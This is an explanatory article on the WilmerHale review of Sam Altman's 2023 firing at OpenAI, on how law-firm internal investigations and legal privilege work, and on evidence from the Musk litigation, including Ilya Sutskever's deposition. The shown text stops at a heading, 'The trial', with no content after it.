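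The argument holds only if WilmerHale applied a standard that strict. A lawyer could equally think that directors who catch their chief executive in a lie may choose how to respond, from a warning to dismissal. WilmerHale could then have found several lies and still written that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. The finding is some evidence against the gravest misconduct, such as fraud, because it is hard to imagine lawyers treating dismissal as optional in such cases. It is very weak evidence against ordinary dishonesty towards directors.

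### The committee's recommendation and the board's vote

After reviewing WilmerHale's findings, Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and they expressed full confidence in both men. The summary contains no recommendation from WilmerHale that Altman should stay. The board endorsed the decision and also expressed full confidence in the two men. Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that they were the right leaders for OpenAI, and Altman got his board seat back.

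OpenAI wrote that the board had based its confidence on WilmerHale's record and that it had followed the committee's recommendation. But if the prior board had been free to keep or dismiss Altman, the findings alone were not enough for the new board to decide which to do. It had to weigh other things, such as how well Altman ran the company, how the staff would react to a second dismissal, and how far the directors trusted him. OpenAI published no reasoning on any of these.

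When the new board decided whether to endorse Altman's return, he had been back at work for more than three months. Unlike the old board, it was judging a choice that OpenAI had already acted on, and a vote against him would have meant a second crisis.

Until that day, the only director outside the Special Committee was Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman in November. The unanimous conclusion presumably included him. If so, he had changed his position, but he could still have believed that the firing was justified and thought that, after the staff revolt, OpenAI was better off with Altman in charge.

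In their reply in The Economist, Taylor and Summers gave as a further reason for their confidence that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" on all relevant issues over six months of nearly daily contact with the company. This was their own impression, not a WilmerHale finding, and it is weak evidence about 2023. As another reader pointed out under *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, Altman could be expected to be open with new directors at first, and the dispute was about what he had told the old ones.

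### What the summary leaves out

The published summary does not address the following points, though WilmerHale may have reached conclusions on them and given them to the committee in its briefings.

- It contains no finding on whether Altman misled the directors. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement on 8 March that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Taylor and Summers later confirmed that both women had given the review "ample input". Readers of the summary cannot tell whether the lawyers believed them.

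- It does not address any specific allegation. Toner has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The New York Times reported that some directors were concerned about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman had set up. According to The Wall Street Journal, directors who compared notes concluded that Altman had left one of them with the misleading impression that another wanted Toner off the board. Altman apologised on the day the summary came out for how he had dealt with a former director whom he believed to be harming OpenAI. He did not name her or admit to deceiving anyone.

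- There is no separate finding about Brockman. His removal from the board was part of WilmerHale's assignment, and the new board declared its confidence in him, but the summary does not explain why the prior board removed him or whether it had good reason to.

- The five days after the firing are also missing. The summary does not cover the employees' letter, Microsoft's part in the talks, or how the prior board came to reverse its decision. The lawyers found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, but the summary has no account of how the company came so close to collapse.

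- The summary attributes no advice to WilmerHale on how OpenAI should change its governance. The board announced several reforms the same day, but did not say whether any of them came from the lawyers or responded to a problem they had found.

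## How do law-firm investigations work, and how far can they be trusted?

WilmerHale may have told Taylor and Summers far more than OpenAI published. In an internal investigation, an organisation pays for an inquiry into its own conduct, usually by lawyers, and then decides who may see the results. American law protects the lawyers' files from outsiders, but a company that shares too much can lose that protection, so even a board with nothing to hide has a reason to publish only a short summary. Outsiders who can't read the findings have to judge an investigation largely by who commissioned it and how the lawyers worked.

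### From a complaint to a report

In January 1976, accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, an American drug company, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's response, recounted by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), is still a fair outline of how an investigation runs. The company's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, decided with outside lawyers and the chairman to investigate. The chairman wrote to managers abroad that Thomas would determine the "nature and magnitude" of any such payments, and enclosed a questionnaire. The lawyers then interviewed those managers and about 33 other people. In March, the company reported some of the payments to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

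Upjohn's management could run its own inquiry because the suspicion fell on a subsidiary. When a chief executive or directors are under suspicion, a board will often give the investigation to a committee of directors who were not involved, and the committee hires an outside firm. OpenAI did this, with Taylor and Summers as the committee. Whoever commissions the investigation is the lawyers' client, and the client sets the mandate, receives the findings and decides who else gets them.

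An investigation's mandate can be narrow. After the energy trader Enron disclosed huge losses in autumn 2001, its board asked a committee to examine the company's dealings with partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and other employees. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, wrote that the board had not asked them why Enron went bankrupt. They also listed subjects beyond their authority, such as share sales by insiders and the management of employees' retirement plans. These limits were sensible for a committee with three months, but they meant that the report did not clear anyone of wrongdoing in the areas it left out.

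Lawyers usually collect documents early so that they can question witnesses about them. William Powers, who chaired the Enron committee, told a U.S. House hearing that the committee had reviewed over 400,000 pages and interviewed 60 people. It had to untangle about two dozen complicated transactions, whereas much of the OpenAI dispute was about what a few people had told each other. That may help explain why WilmerHale's 30,000 documents look modest by comparison.

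Private lawyers cannot force outsiders to talk. Fastow and two former colleagues refused to answer most or all of the Enron committee's questions. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, never made its accountants available and withheld its crucial working papers for 2001. Powers and his colleagues warned that information from these sources could change their conclusions. OpenAI gave no comparable list of gaps in WilmerHale's evidence.

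Company lawyers usually begin an employee's interview with an "Upjohn warning". They explain that they represent the company, not the employee. They also say that the conversation is confidential, but that the confidentiality belongs to the company, which may later pass on what the employee said, including to the government. The warning keeps employees from mistaking the company's lawyer for their own. It also helps lawyers prove later that employees knew the company was questioning them to get legal advice. The Supreme Court relied on the fact that Upjohn's employees knew this, though it did not prescribe the warning.

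Law-firm investigations can put employees at legal risk. In 2012 General Cable, a Kentucky company, found accounting errors at its Brazilian subsidiary and hired the law firm Morgan Lewis to investigate. The following October, Morgan Lewis's lawyers summarised 12 witness interviews for the SEC. According to Cohen & Gresser's *Mom (as Always) Was Right*, the company's cooperation was later a key factor in the SEC's decision to charge executives of the subsidiary with fraud.

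An employee who has just heard such a warning has good reason to be careful. The warning may also partly explain why one witness in the WilmerHale review saw no way to share information confidentially. Lawyers cannot promise to keep a witness's account from their client without the client's permission. A committee could agree in advance to hear some accounts without names, but OpenAI has not said whether Taylor and Summers considered this.

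### What privilege protects

Upjohn's disclosure led the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to demand the questionnaires and the lawyers' interview notes. Upjohn refused, citing attorney–client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. It also cited the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation.

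When the client is a company, it is not obvious whose conversations with the lawyers are privileged. An appeals court once limited attorney-client privilege to the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. It feared that a wider privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and would create a broad "zone of silence".

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit. It reasoned that lawyers need facts before they can give advice, and that junior and middle-ranking employees often have those facts and can get a company into serious legal trouble on their own. Under the narrower test, a lawyer would have to either interview these employees without privilege or interview only top executives and perhaps never learn what had happened. The justices thought this would lead companies to investigate themselves less thoroughly.

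But the privilege covers communications, not the facts behind them. An opponent in court could not normally make Adam D'Angelo reveal what he told WilmerHale, but could ask him under oath what Altman had told the board. This is why so much about November 2023 could come out at the Musk trial while WilmerHale's files stayed closed. The justices left open whether the privilege also covers interviews with people who have left the company, as Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had left OpenAI's board.

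Thomas's notes had further protection because they contained his own views on which answers mattered and what to ask next. Under the federal rules, an opponent can sometimes obtain lawyers' preparatory documents by showing a substantial need for them and no other reasonable way to get the same information. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an opponent needs a far stronger justification to obtain notes of what witnesses told a lawyer, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking. It did not decide whether any justification could be strong enough.

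Privilege also depends on why the client hired the lawyers, since it covers legal advice but not business advice. Shareholders suing the utility FirstEnergy over a bribery scheme argued that its internal investigations were really for business purposes. A trial judge agreed and ordered the company to hand over the files, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit overturned that order in October 2025. The appeals judges found that FirstEnergy had wanted legal advice about serious legal threats, and that also using the advice for business decisions made no difference (Anders, Jackson and Holt, *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work-Product Protections in Internal Investigations*, 2025). The full court declined to reconsider the case the next month (Bloomberg Law, *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid*, 2025).

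FirstEnergy faced criminal investigations, regulators and many shareholder lawsuits when it hired its lawyers. Taylor had presented OpenAI's review as one of several steps to stabilise the company, which sounds more like a business purpose. Still, the disputed dismissal of a chief executive carries plenty of legal risk, and by the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, also having a commercial motive would not defeat the privilege. That ruling does not bind courts in California or Delaware.

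The privilege belongs to the company, so the company can waive it. OpenAI's board could have published WilmerHale's findings in full if it had been willing to accept the legal consequences.

### How sharing findings can waive the protection

Lawyers who describe their interviews to a regulator can end up in a dispute over the interview notes, as General Cable's did. Its law firm, Morgan Lewis, gave the SEC what the firm called "oral downloads" of the interviews, but no notes. When the SEC sued former employees, the employees demanded the notes so that they could defend themselves with the same material. Morgan Lewis replied that describing the interviews had not waived the legal protection for the notes.

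In December 2017, a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled against the firm in *SEC v. Herrera*. He saw almost no difference between handing over the interview memoranda and describing their substance aloud. His order covered the memoranda and the lawyers' underlying notes.

The firm had also shown the SEC a slide presentation of facts, including the names of the people it had interviewed, but the judge did not treat this as a waiver of the protection. Sharing interview memoranda with General Cable's auditors did not waive it either. *Oral Downloads of Interview Memoranda to Government Regulators Waive Work Product Protection* explains that the judge thought the company and its accountants had a common interest.

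Three WilmerHale lawyers, Johnson, McGuire and daCunha (2018), called the result of the case a potential "Hobson's choice" in *Preserving Privilege in Government Investigations in Light of SEC v. Herrera*. A company could cooperate fully with the government and risk having to give its files to other opponents, or protect the files and risk looking uncooperative. They suggested that lawyers might preserve privilege by offering high-level conclusions instead of detailed accounts of individual interviews. The FirstEnergy ruling later supported this approach, since the judges held that disclosing "bare conclusions" had not waived privilege.

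OpenAI's summary consists almost entirely of high-level conclusions, which fits advice that WilmerHale's lawyers had published six years earlier. That advice was about talks with the government, but a public statement can reach every possible opponent at once, so a board worried about lawsuits had an understandable reason to keep the summary short.

But Johnson and colleagues also noted that historical facts are not privileged, and that a company can present them without revealing what witnesses told its lawyers. On that view, OpenAI could probably have used emails, board papers and other existing records to publish a chronology of when directors learned of particular events and what they did next. Unrecorded conversations would have been harder to include, and each added detail would have given an opponent more to argue about. Privilege therefore explains the absence of interview accounts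 much better than the absence of any dates or specific allegations.

### Why a board might want to hear the findings aloud

Courts protect lawyers' notes partly so that lawyers will keep writing them. In a 1947 case that it later quoted in *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court warned that without such protection "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". A lawyer who doubts that the protection will hold has the same reason not to write things down.

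A spoken briefing has advantages for a board that wants to settle a leadership question and move on. It is quicker to prepare than a written one and leaves no finished report for anyone to leak or demand in court. Lawyers can also give tentative views of people's honesty that they would hesitate to put on paper.

A written report that stays between lawyers and client is in principle as privileged as an oral one. FirstEnergy had written reports from two law firms and kept them private. An oral report gives some extra protection if a judge later rules that privilege does not apply, or if someone discloses the findings carelessly. But the lawyers' notes still exist, and people can repeat what they heard. General Cable's lawyers learned that telling outsiders the findings can be as risky as sending them the documents.

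A board that receives only an oral briefing has no fixed account of the evidence. To write a report, lawyers have to connect each conclusion to a document or a witness, and directors can reread any passage they doubt. After a briefing, directors have to rely on their notes and memories. Those who join later may have little to read, and if two people who attended remember a finding differently, there may be no text to settle it. Taylor and Summers may have had no written report, since OpenAI mentioned only briefings.

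### How Delaware's courts test a committee

A company can call a committee independent without proving it to anyone. In one situation, though, Delaware's courts make the company prove it.

Shareholders sometimes sue directors on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. A board normally controls its company's lawsuits, but a court will let a shareholder continue the suit if too many of the directors are implicated. The board's remaining option is to appoint a special litigation committee of uninvolved directors to investigate and decide whether the suit should continue. Delaware's Supreme Court approved this kind of committee in *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* in 1981, and the court in *Kaplan v. Wyatt* later called it "a new creature".

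In *Zapata*, a shareholder accused directors of changing the timing of a stock option plan to save themselves tax at the company's expense. The board appointed two new directors to a committee, which concluded that the case should end. This was a problem because the accused directors had chosen the people who would judge their conduct.

The court answered with a two-step test, which Delaware's chief justice restated four decades later in *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C.* (Seitz, 2022). First, the company has to show that the committee was independent, acted in good faith, investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. The judge presumes none of this, and a genuine factual dispute about any of it means the lawsuit goes on. Second, even if the committee passes, the judge may still consider whether ending the case is in the company's interest.

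OpenAI's Special Committee did not have to meet this standard, because it was not trying to end a lawsuit and the OpenAI nonprofit had no shareholders to bring one. But *Zapata* is a useful benchmark because it also deals with board members who must judge the people they work with.

The software company Oracle shows how a very thorough investigation can fail. In early 2001, its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors sold shares shortly before Oracle announced disappointing results. Ellison sold more than $894 million worth. Shareholders alleged insider trading. The board committee that investigated the claims consisted of two Stanford professors, one of them a former SEC commissioner, who had both become directors months after the sales. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee produced a 1,110-page report, which concluded that Oracle should not pursue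 the claims (Strine 2003, *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*).

Leo Strine, the judge, refused to end the case. One of the accused directors was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the committee members. Another had directed millions of dollars to Stanford. Ellison had given Stanford millions more and had been considering a $170 million scholarship programme there around the time the two professors joined Oracle's board. A reasonable doubt about the committee's impartiality was enough for Strine to refuse, so he did not have to find that these ties had changed the outcome.

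The committee's very long report left out several of the Stanford ties. They came out because the shareholders' lawyers could demand evidence and question the committee members under oath. Without a lawsuit, the public would have had only the report's length and the professors' excellent reputations to judge by, and both suggested that the committee could be trusted.

Personal ties do not always disqualify a committee. *Diep* concerned El Pollo Loco, a restaurant chain whose executives and largest shareholder sold about $130 million of stock in 2015. One committee member, Carol Lynton, had worked at the same bank as an accused investor's representative, Dean Kehler, in the 1980s and had dined with him and his wife about 20 times since. The trial judge thought Lynton's independence was a closer call than a fellow committee member's, but accepted it. The state's Supreme Court agreed in 2022,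 over a dissent.

Seitz gave several reasons. El Pollo Loco's committee, unlike Oracle's, had disclosed its members' ties at the outset, and none of its members had been on the board at the time of the share sales. Its lawyers had never worked for the company before. A third member, whose independence nobody disputed, had joined in the conclusions. The committee had also reviewed more than 249,000 documents, met formally 16 times and written a 377-page report.

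A committee can also spoil its own work by announcing its conclusion too early. Strine noted that before the committee at the healthcare company HealthSouth had investigated, its chair declared in a press release that the chief executive had not acted with the state of mind needed for wrongdoing.

Delaware's courts have since adapted the *Zapata* approach to a dispute between two committees of the same company. In 2020 a committee at the office-rental company WeWork was suing SoftBank, its putative controlling shareholder, for abandoning a $3 billion offer to buy shares. After control of the company changed, the board set up a new committee, which decided that the first had no authority to continue and told management to seek dismissal. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board* describes how the judge applied a similar test to the new committee's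 decision, and Morris James reports that the committee could not have the suit dismissed. The judge would not assume that a new committee could undo an earlier one's work just because control of the company had changed.

Dallum noted in the *Willamette Law Review* in 2009 that judges rarely refuse a committee's request to end a case. The rule's greater value may be that committees expect questions about their independence and have to keep a record they can use to answer them.

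### What Enron's board published

Enron's committee had one of the weaker claims to independence in these cases, but its report was unusually blunt. The board created the committee on 28 October 2001 and asked Powers, the dean of the University of Texas law school, to become a director and lead it. Another of its three members, Herbert Winokur, had been an Enron director since 1985 and had chaired the board's Finance Committee, which had considered some of the transactions under investigation. Winokur's membership would have been hard to defend under the test Delaware applies to litigation committees.

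The committee's lawyers came from Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, a predecessor of WilmerHale. The committee's report, dated 1 February 2002, named the people who had profited and estimated their gains, including at least $30 million for Fastow. It found that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year. CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quoted the report's conclusion that much of the damage "should and could have been avoided". Powers told Congress that the board, which had commissioned the report, had failed in its duty of oversight.

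The report still left important questions open. The committee had interviewed Ken Lay, Enron's chief executive, for about four hours. Lay had known that Enron was using its own stock to cover investment losses, but told the committee he had assumed this was acceptable because the accountants had approved it. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Powers would not say whether he found that credible, and said others would need to go much further. The committee was also supposed to recommend discipline, but it made no recommendations. Powers said the members were exhausted and had wanted to get the report out, and that the lack of recommendations did not mean nobody deserved punishment.

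Readers could see these gaps because the committee had published its evidence and described its limits. Members of Congress could ask Powers about a particular interview, or about the documents Andersen had withheld. By contrast, OpenAI's summary is so short that it is hard to tell which questions its lawyers tried and failed to answer.

| Company | Who investigated | What outsiders got | What followed |
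|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Board committee with outside lawyers | A full report, including its limits | Congressional hearings |
| General Cable | Outside law firm hired by the company | Spoken interview summaries for the SEC | A penalty for the company, charges against former employees and a ruling that the firm had to disclose its notes |
| FirstEnergy | Two outside law firms | Limited disclosures to the government and auditors | An appeals court protected the files |
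| Oracle | Two new directors with outside lawyers | A 1,110-page report for the court | The judge refused to end the lawsuit |
| El Pollo Loco | Three newer directors with outside lawyers | A 377-page report for the court | The judge ended the lawsuit |

The companies that disclosed most had strong reasons to do so. Enron was already bankrupt, and Congress wanted answers. Oracle and El Pollo Loco needed a judge's approval to end lawsuits, so their committees had to show how they reached their conclusions. OpenAI needed no one's approval to keep Altman, and it had a valuable business to protect. Five cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that how much the public learns depends at least as much on the client's situation as on the law firm's standards.

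### Lawyers paid by the body they examine

When a law firm investigates a company for its board, the company pays the bill. The firm may also hope for more work from the company or from its directors, who often sit on other boards. Fewer boards might hire a firm known for embarrassing its clients. These incentives could soften a report without any lawyer lying. The firm could read its mandate narrowly, not pursue a lead from a difficult witness, or choose the mildest accurate wording for a finding.

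Courts look for some of these pressures. In the Oracle case, Strine noted that the committee's law firm, Simpson Thacher, had once done modest work for Oracle and had earned fees from another company where one of the accused was a director. The shareholders did not challenge the firm's independence. The two professors, who earned $250 an hour for their committee work, had agreed to give up the money if the court thought it compromised them. Unlike past fees, the hope of future fees leaves no record, so a firm with no earlier connection to its client may still be under pressure.

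The usual defence is that if a firm's investigations turn out to be whitewashes, regulators and judges won't believe it, and it will be less useful to its next client. Delaware's courts make a similar argument about directors. In *Diep*, the trial judge thought Lynton's standing in the restaurant industry gave her a reason to act independently, and Seitz agreed that the committee members were unlikely to sacrifice their reputations for Kehler.

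Lawyers also have professional duties. The American Bar Association's ethics code, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Upjohn*, requires them to use "independent professional judgment" to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. A lawyer who hides the truth from a client in serious legal danger serves that client badly. These duties are a good reason to believe WilmerHale gave Taylor and Summers honest advice. They are a weaker reason to expect a complete public account, because the lawyers' duty is to their client and includes keeping its secrets.

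Secrecy also weakens the argument from reputation. Outsiders could find fault with the Enron and Oracle reports because they could read them or question the people who wrote them. If a client publishes only conclusions, a careful investigation and a superficial one can look the same to outsiders. The client will know more but may be content with either. Witnesses can notice if the published version leaves out everything they described, but they can't tell whether the lawyers disbelieved them, thought the matter unimportant, or told the client privately.

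## What was never published, and what has come out since?

WilmerHale probably never wrote a report that OpenAI could have published. In April 2026, the journalist Ronan Farrow said that he and Andrew Marantz, who had spent a year and a half investigating Sam Altman for The New Yorker, had confirmed that the firm delivered its findings only in spoken briefings. Elon Musk's lawsuit has revealed much of the material the prior board had when it fired Altman, but almost nothing about how WilmerHale assessed it.

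### Spoken findings

Farrow gave his account in an interview, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. He said that the lack of a written report had shocked many people at OpenAI and struck many of the legal experts he consulted as extraordinary. All that ever emerged, he said, was a press release of 800 words. (He was presumably counting the whole announcement, including the news about directors. The part about the review is roughly half that.)

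Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, also wrote that the investigation had produced no written report, but it was summarising Farrow and Marantz's article, so it does not independently confirm the claim. The claim depends on those two reporters and on sources whom Farrow did not name in the interview.

Farrow and Marantz's account fits OpenAI's summary, which mentions only briefings. OODA Loop's reference to a submitted report may have been a loose description of the findings. Farrow and Marantz's version is more likely because they looked into this particular question and OODA Loop probably did not.

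Some written records of the review exist. Lawyers who interview dozens of people normally take notes, and an exhibit in the Musk case consists of resolutions for the board to adopt. But there seems to be no document in which the lawyers set out each allegation, the evidence for and against it, and their conclusion.

Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's work on the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports of hundreds of pages. The comparison shows that the firm can produce a long report, but it is less useful for judging what OpenAI should have done, because Enron was bankrupt and under investigation by Congress when its report came out.

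### Who heard the findings?

Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had received the oral briefing. Farrow says Altman replied that he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thought Altman's answer appeared to be untrue, but said Altman might have been misinformed. Farrow added that some board members were already saying the briefing should have happened.

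Altman was the subject of the review and should not have been present when the lawyers discussed him, so he could easily have been wrong about who was there. The two sides may also have meant different things by a briefing. If Taylor told new directors over the phone that the review had gone fine, Altman might have counted that as a briefing, while a director who expected to hear from the lawyers might not have.

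Still, directors reportedly complained that they should have had a proper briefing, which they would have had no reason to do if they had received one. That makes the denial more believable than Altman's answer, although the denial comes from an unnamed person and the complaint reached the public second-hand.

If only Taylor and Summers heard the lawyers' findings, Taylor is the only current director who did, since Summers has left. Adam D'Angelo has his own memories of the firing, and he may have learned more than the public did as a member of the board that endorsed Altman in March 2024. Directors who joined later would have only the published summary and what Taylor could tell them from memory. They could not check whether WilmerHale believed the people who accused Altman of lying, which most boards would want to know about their chief executive.

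### Did OpenAI need a written report?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to get a written report of the review. Farrow listed stricter requirements for written records of internal investigations among the reforms lawmakers could consider, which suggests that the current rules are loose.

One can reasonably argue that a written report was unnecessary. Taylor and Summers had one urgent decision to make, and they could question the lawyers directly for as long as they liked. On this view, a report would have given the two directors no new information, while adding expense and some legal risk in the year Musk filed his current lawsuit.

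That is a good argument if the review was meant only to help two people decide. But the full board also based its confidence in Altman on the review, and Taylor and Summers later cited it in The Economist to rebut two former directors. A board has a much stronger reason to want findings in writing if it relies on them in public and expects future directors to rely on them too.

Farrow also said that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could request the documents behind the review under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which lets them demand certain company records. The request might fail because the nonprofit's board commissioned the review, while public investors would own shares in the business, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI could also claim privilege, and there is no written report for shareholders to inspect.

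### What the lawsuit forced out

In American civil cases, each side must give the other relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. In July 2025, Thomas Hixson, a federal magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's firing. He agreed that they were "relevant" to Musk's claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust, according to *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025). Hixson also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Greg Brockman, according to *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (MLex, 2025). Musk had to produce documents to support his claim that OpenAI had broken a contract.

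Musk's lawyers received the documents under the order, but the public saw only what the parties later filed or showed in court. Relevant documents can still be privileged, so an order of this kind would not normally require disclosure of a law firm's interview notes.

A second dispute was over a memo about Brockman that Ilya Sutskever had written in 2023 and sent to the board. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that "various lawyers" had copies, and his lawyer told him not to say more about who else might have one. Molo complained that he should already have received the memo. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Molo's side had never asked for it.

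Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce the Brockman memo, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on 31 October. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) quotes her as writing that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman. So the prior board had a written case against Brockman when it removed him as chair, but the summary contains no finding on that case.

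### Sutskever's memo about Altman

The most detailed evidence of what the directors knew is in the published excerpts of *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025), from the same day of questioning. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial. Sutskever testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors, most likely at D'Angelo's request. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman.

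Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear". At least one director therefore left Altman out on purpose, which helps explain one of WilmerHale's main criticisms, that the directors gave him no chance to address their concerns.

The memo looked weaker under questioning by Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, Tech Brew noted.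 Sutskever had also written that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and he had not thought to check with Brockman.

One of the more serious allegations concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which Musk's lawyers later said Altman had released without a safety review. A section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about sending the model to the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he had thought he knew.

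He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other people, but he knew of no discussion among them about doing so. He said second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, so his testimony strongly supports WilmerHale's finding that they acted without a full inquiry. It shows that they had a long list of allegations and had checked few of them, but not that the allegations were false. Sutskever said he had learned nothing since that changed his view, and Murati, the source of much of the memo, had worked closely with Altman and was in a position to know.

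WilmerHale could have checked the memo's allegations well. It interviewed executives and could have asked Kwon and Lightcap, in an afternoon, the questions the directors never asked them. The firm very likely at least knew of the memo, since it interviewed Sutskever and the directors who received it. Its conclusions about each allegation would be more informative than anything in the published summary.

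The testimony also complicates Murati's March 2024 denial that she had approached the board with complaints about Altman. The denial can be literally true, because Sutskever compiled and sent the memo. But he was also a director, and he thought he had probably shown her the finished version, although he didn't definitely remember doing so.

Farrow and Marantz also obtained more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. Tech Brew quoted his conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some board members took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. Amodei now runs a rival company and left OpenAI before the 2023 dispute, so his notes are little help in establishing what Altman told the board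 that year. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reported that Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in Farrow and Marantz's article.

### The missing weekend

WilmerHale's published findings stop at the firing, but Sutskever's deposition describes some of what came next. He testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also helps run Anthropic, and said the proposal was quickly dropped because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever opposed the merger. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and recalled that Helen Toner was the most supportive.

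He also described a meeting where executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and said this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed with her at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

If this account is accurate, the directors were considering much more drastic steps than replacing one executive, which would help explain why the staff and Microsoft were so alarmed. However, it rests only on Sutskever's memory of events two years earlier. He testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that its value had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

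Eddy also asked him about the review. He said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. He remembered that they had hired a law firm and that it had interviewed him, but not the firm's name. When she asked whether he had any reason to question the investigation's integrity, he answered that he had been "too removed from those procedures" by then, and agreed that he could not judge it either way.

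OpenAI could cite the first answer in its favor, but it is weak evidence, because Sutskever had left the board in November 2023 and gave no sign of having looked into the two men's connections. His second answer is probably typical of witnesses in an internal investigation.

### What the jury was allowed to hear

Eddy's questions suggest that OpenAI's lawyers were considering using the review at trial. Musk's lawyers objected that it would unfairly prejudice the jury, that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively, and that the evidence contained hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it.

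All of these objections had some force. Jurors might defer to a famous law firm instead of weighing the testimony themselves. OpenAI had published WilmerHale's conclusions but not the interviews behind them, so Musk's lawyers could not compare the two. And the press release was far from first-hand evidence, since it was OpenAI's version of what WilmerHale had concluded from what other people had said.

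In an order on 25 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave Musk most of what he wanted. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to mention consulting lawyers, since relying on lawyers' advice is "neither surprising nor controversial". But they could not mention an independent investigation by a prominent firm, and OpenAI could not "bolster" its position by describing the investigation's scope or nature.

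She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits: the board resolutions, the press release with the results, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati.

She wanted to avoid a "mini-trial" about WilmerHale's review. If OpenAI's witnesses had told the jury that the review was independent, Musk's lawyers would have wanted to show that it wasn't. They would have asked who picked the firm, what its instructions were and whom it had failed to interview, and OpenAI would have answered with its own evidence. The jury was there to decide whether OpenAI and its leaders had wronged Musk, and a long argument about WilmerHale would not have helped it do that.

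The order is therefore not a judge's finding that the review lacked independence. Gonzalez Rogers did not assess how WilmerHale conducted it, and she could have made the same ruling about an excellent investigation. She took much the same approach to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, without criticizing them. OpenAI's witnesses could mention negotiating with them over the 2025 restructuring but could not tell the jury what the attorneys general had decided. She did not want a mini-trial on that either, and nobody from their offices would be there to cross-examine.

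The judge also excluded some of Musk's evidence as hearsay. She kept out parts of Tasha McCauley's deposition that quoted a Wall Street Journal article about the firing, because no witness at the trial had written the article. She allowed testimony about the article that Toner and McCauley had written for The Economist.

The judge did not decide in the order whether OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. A ruling for Musk on this might have helped his lawyers obtain more of WilmerHale's work. They kept the review from the jury but learned nothing more about it.

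### The trial

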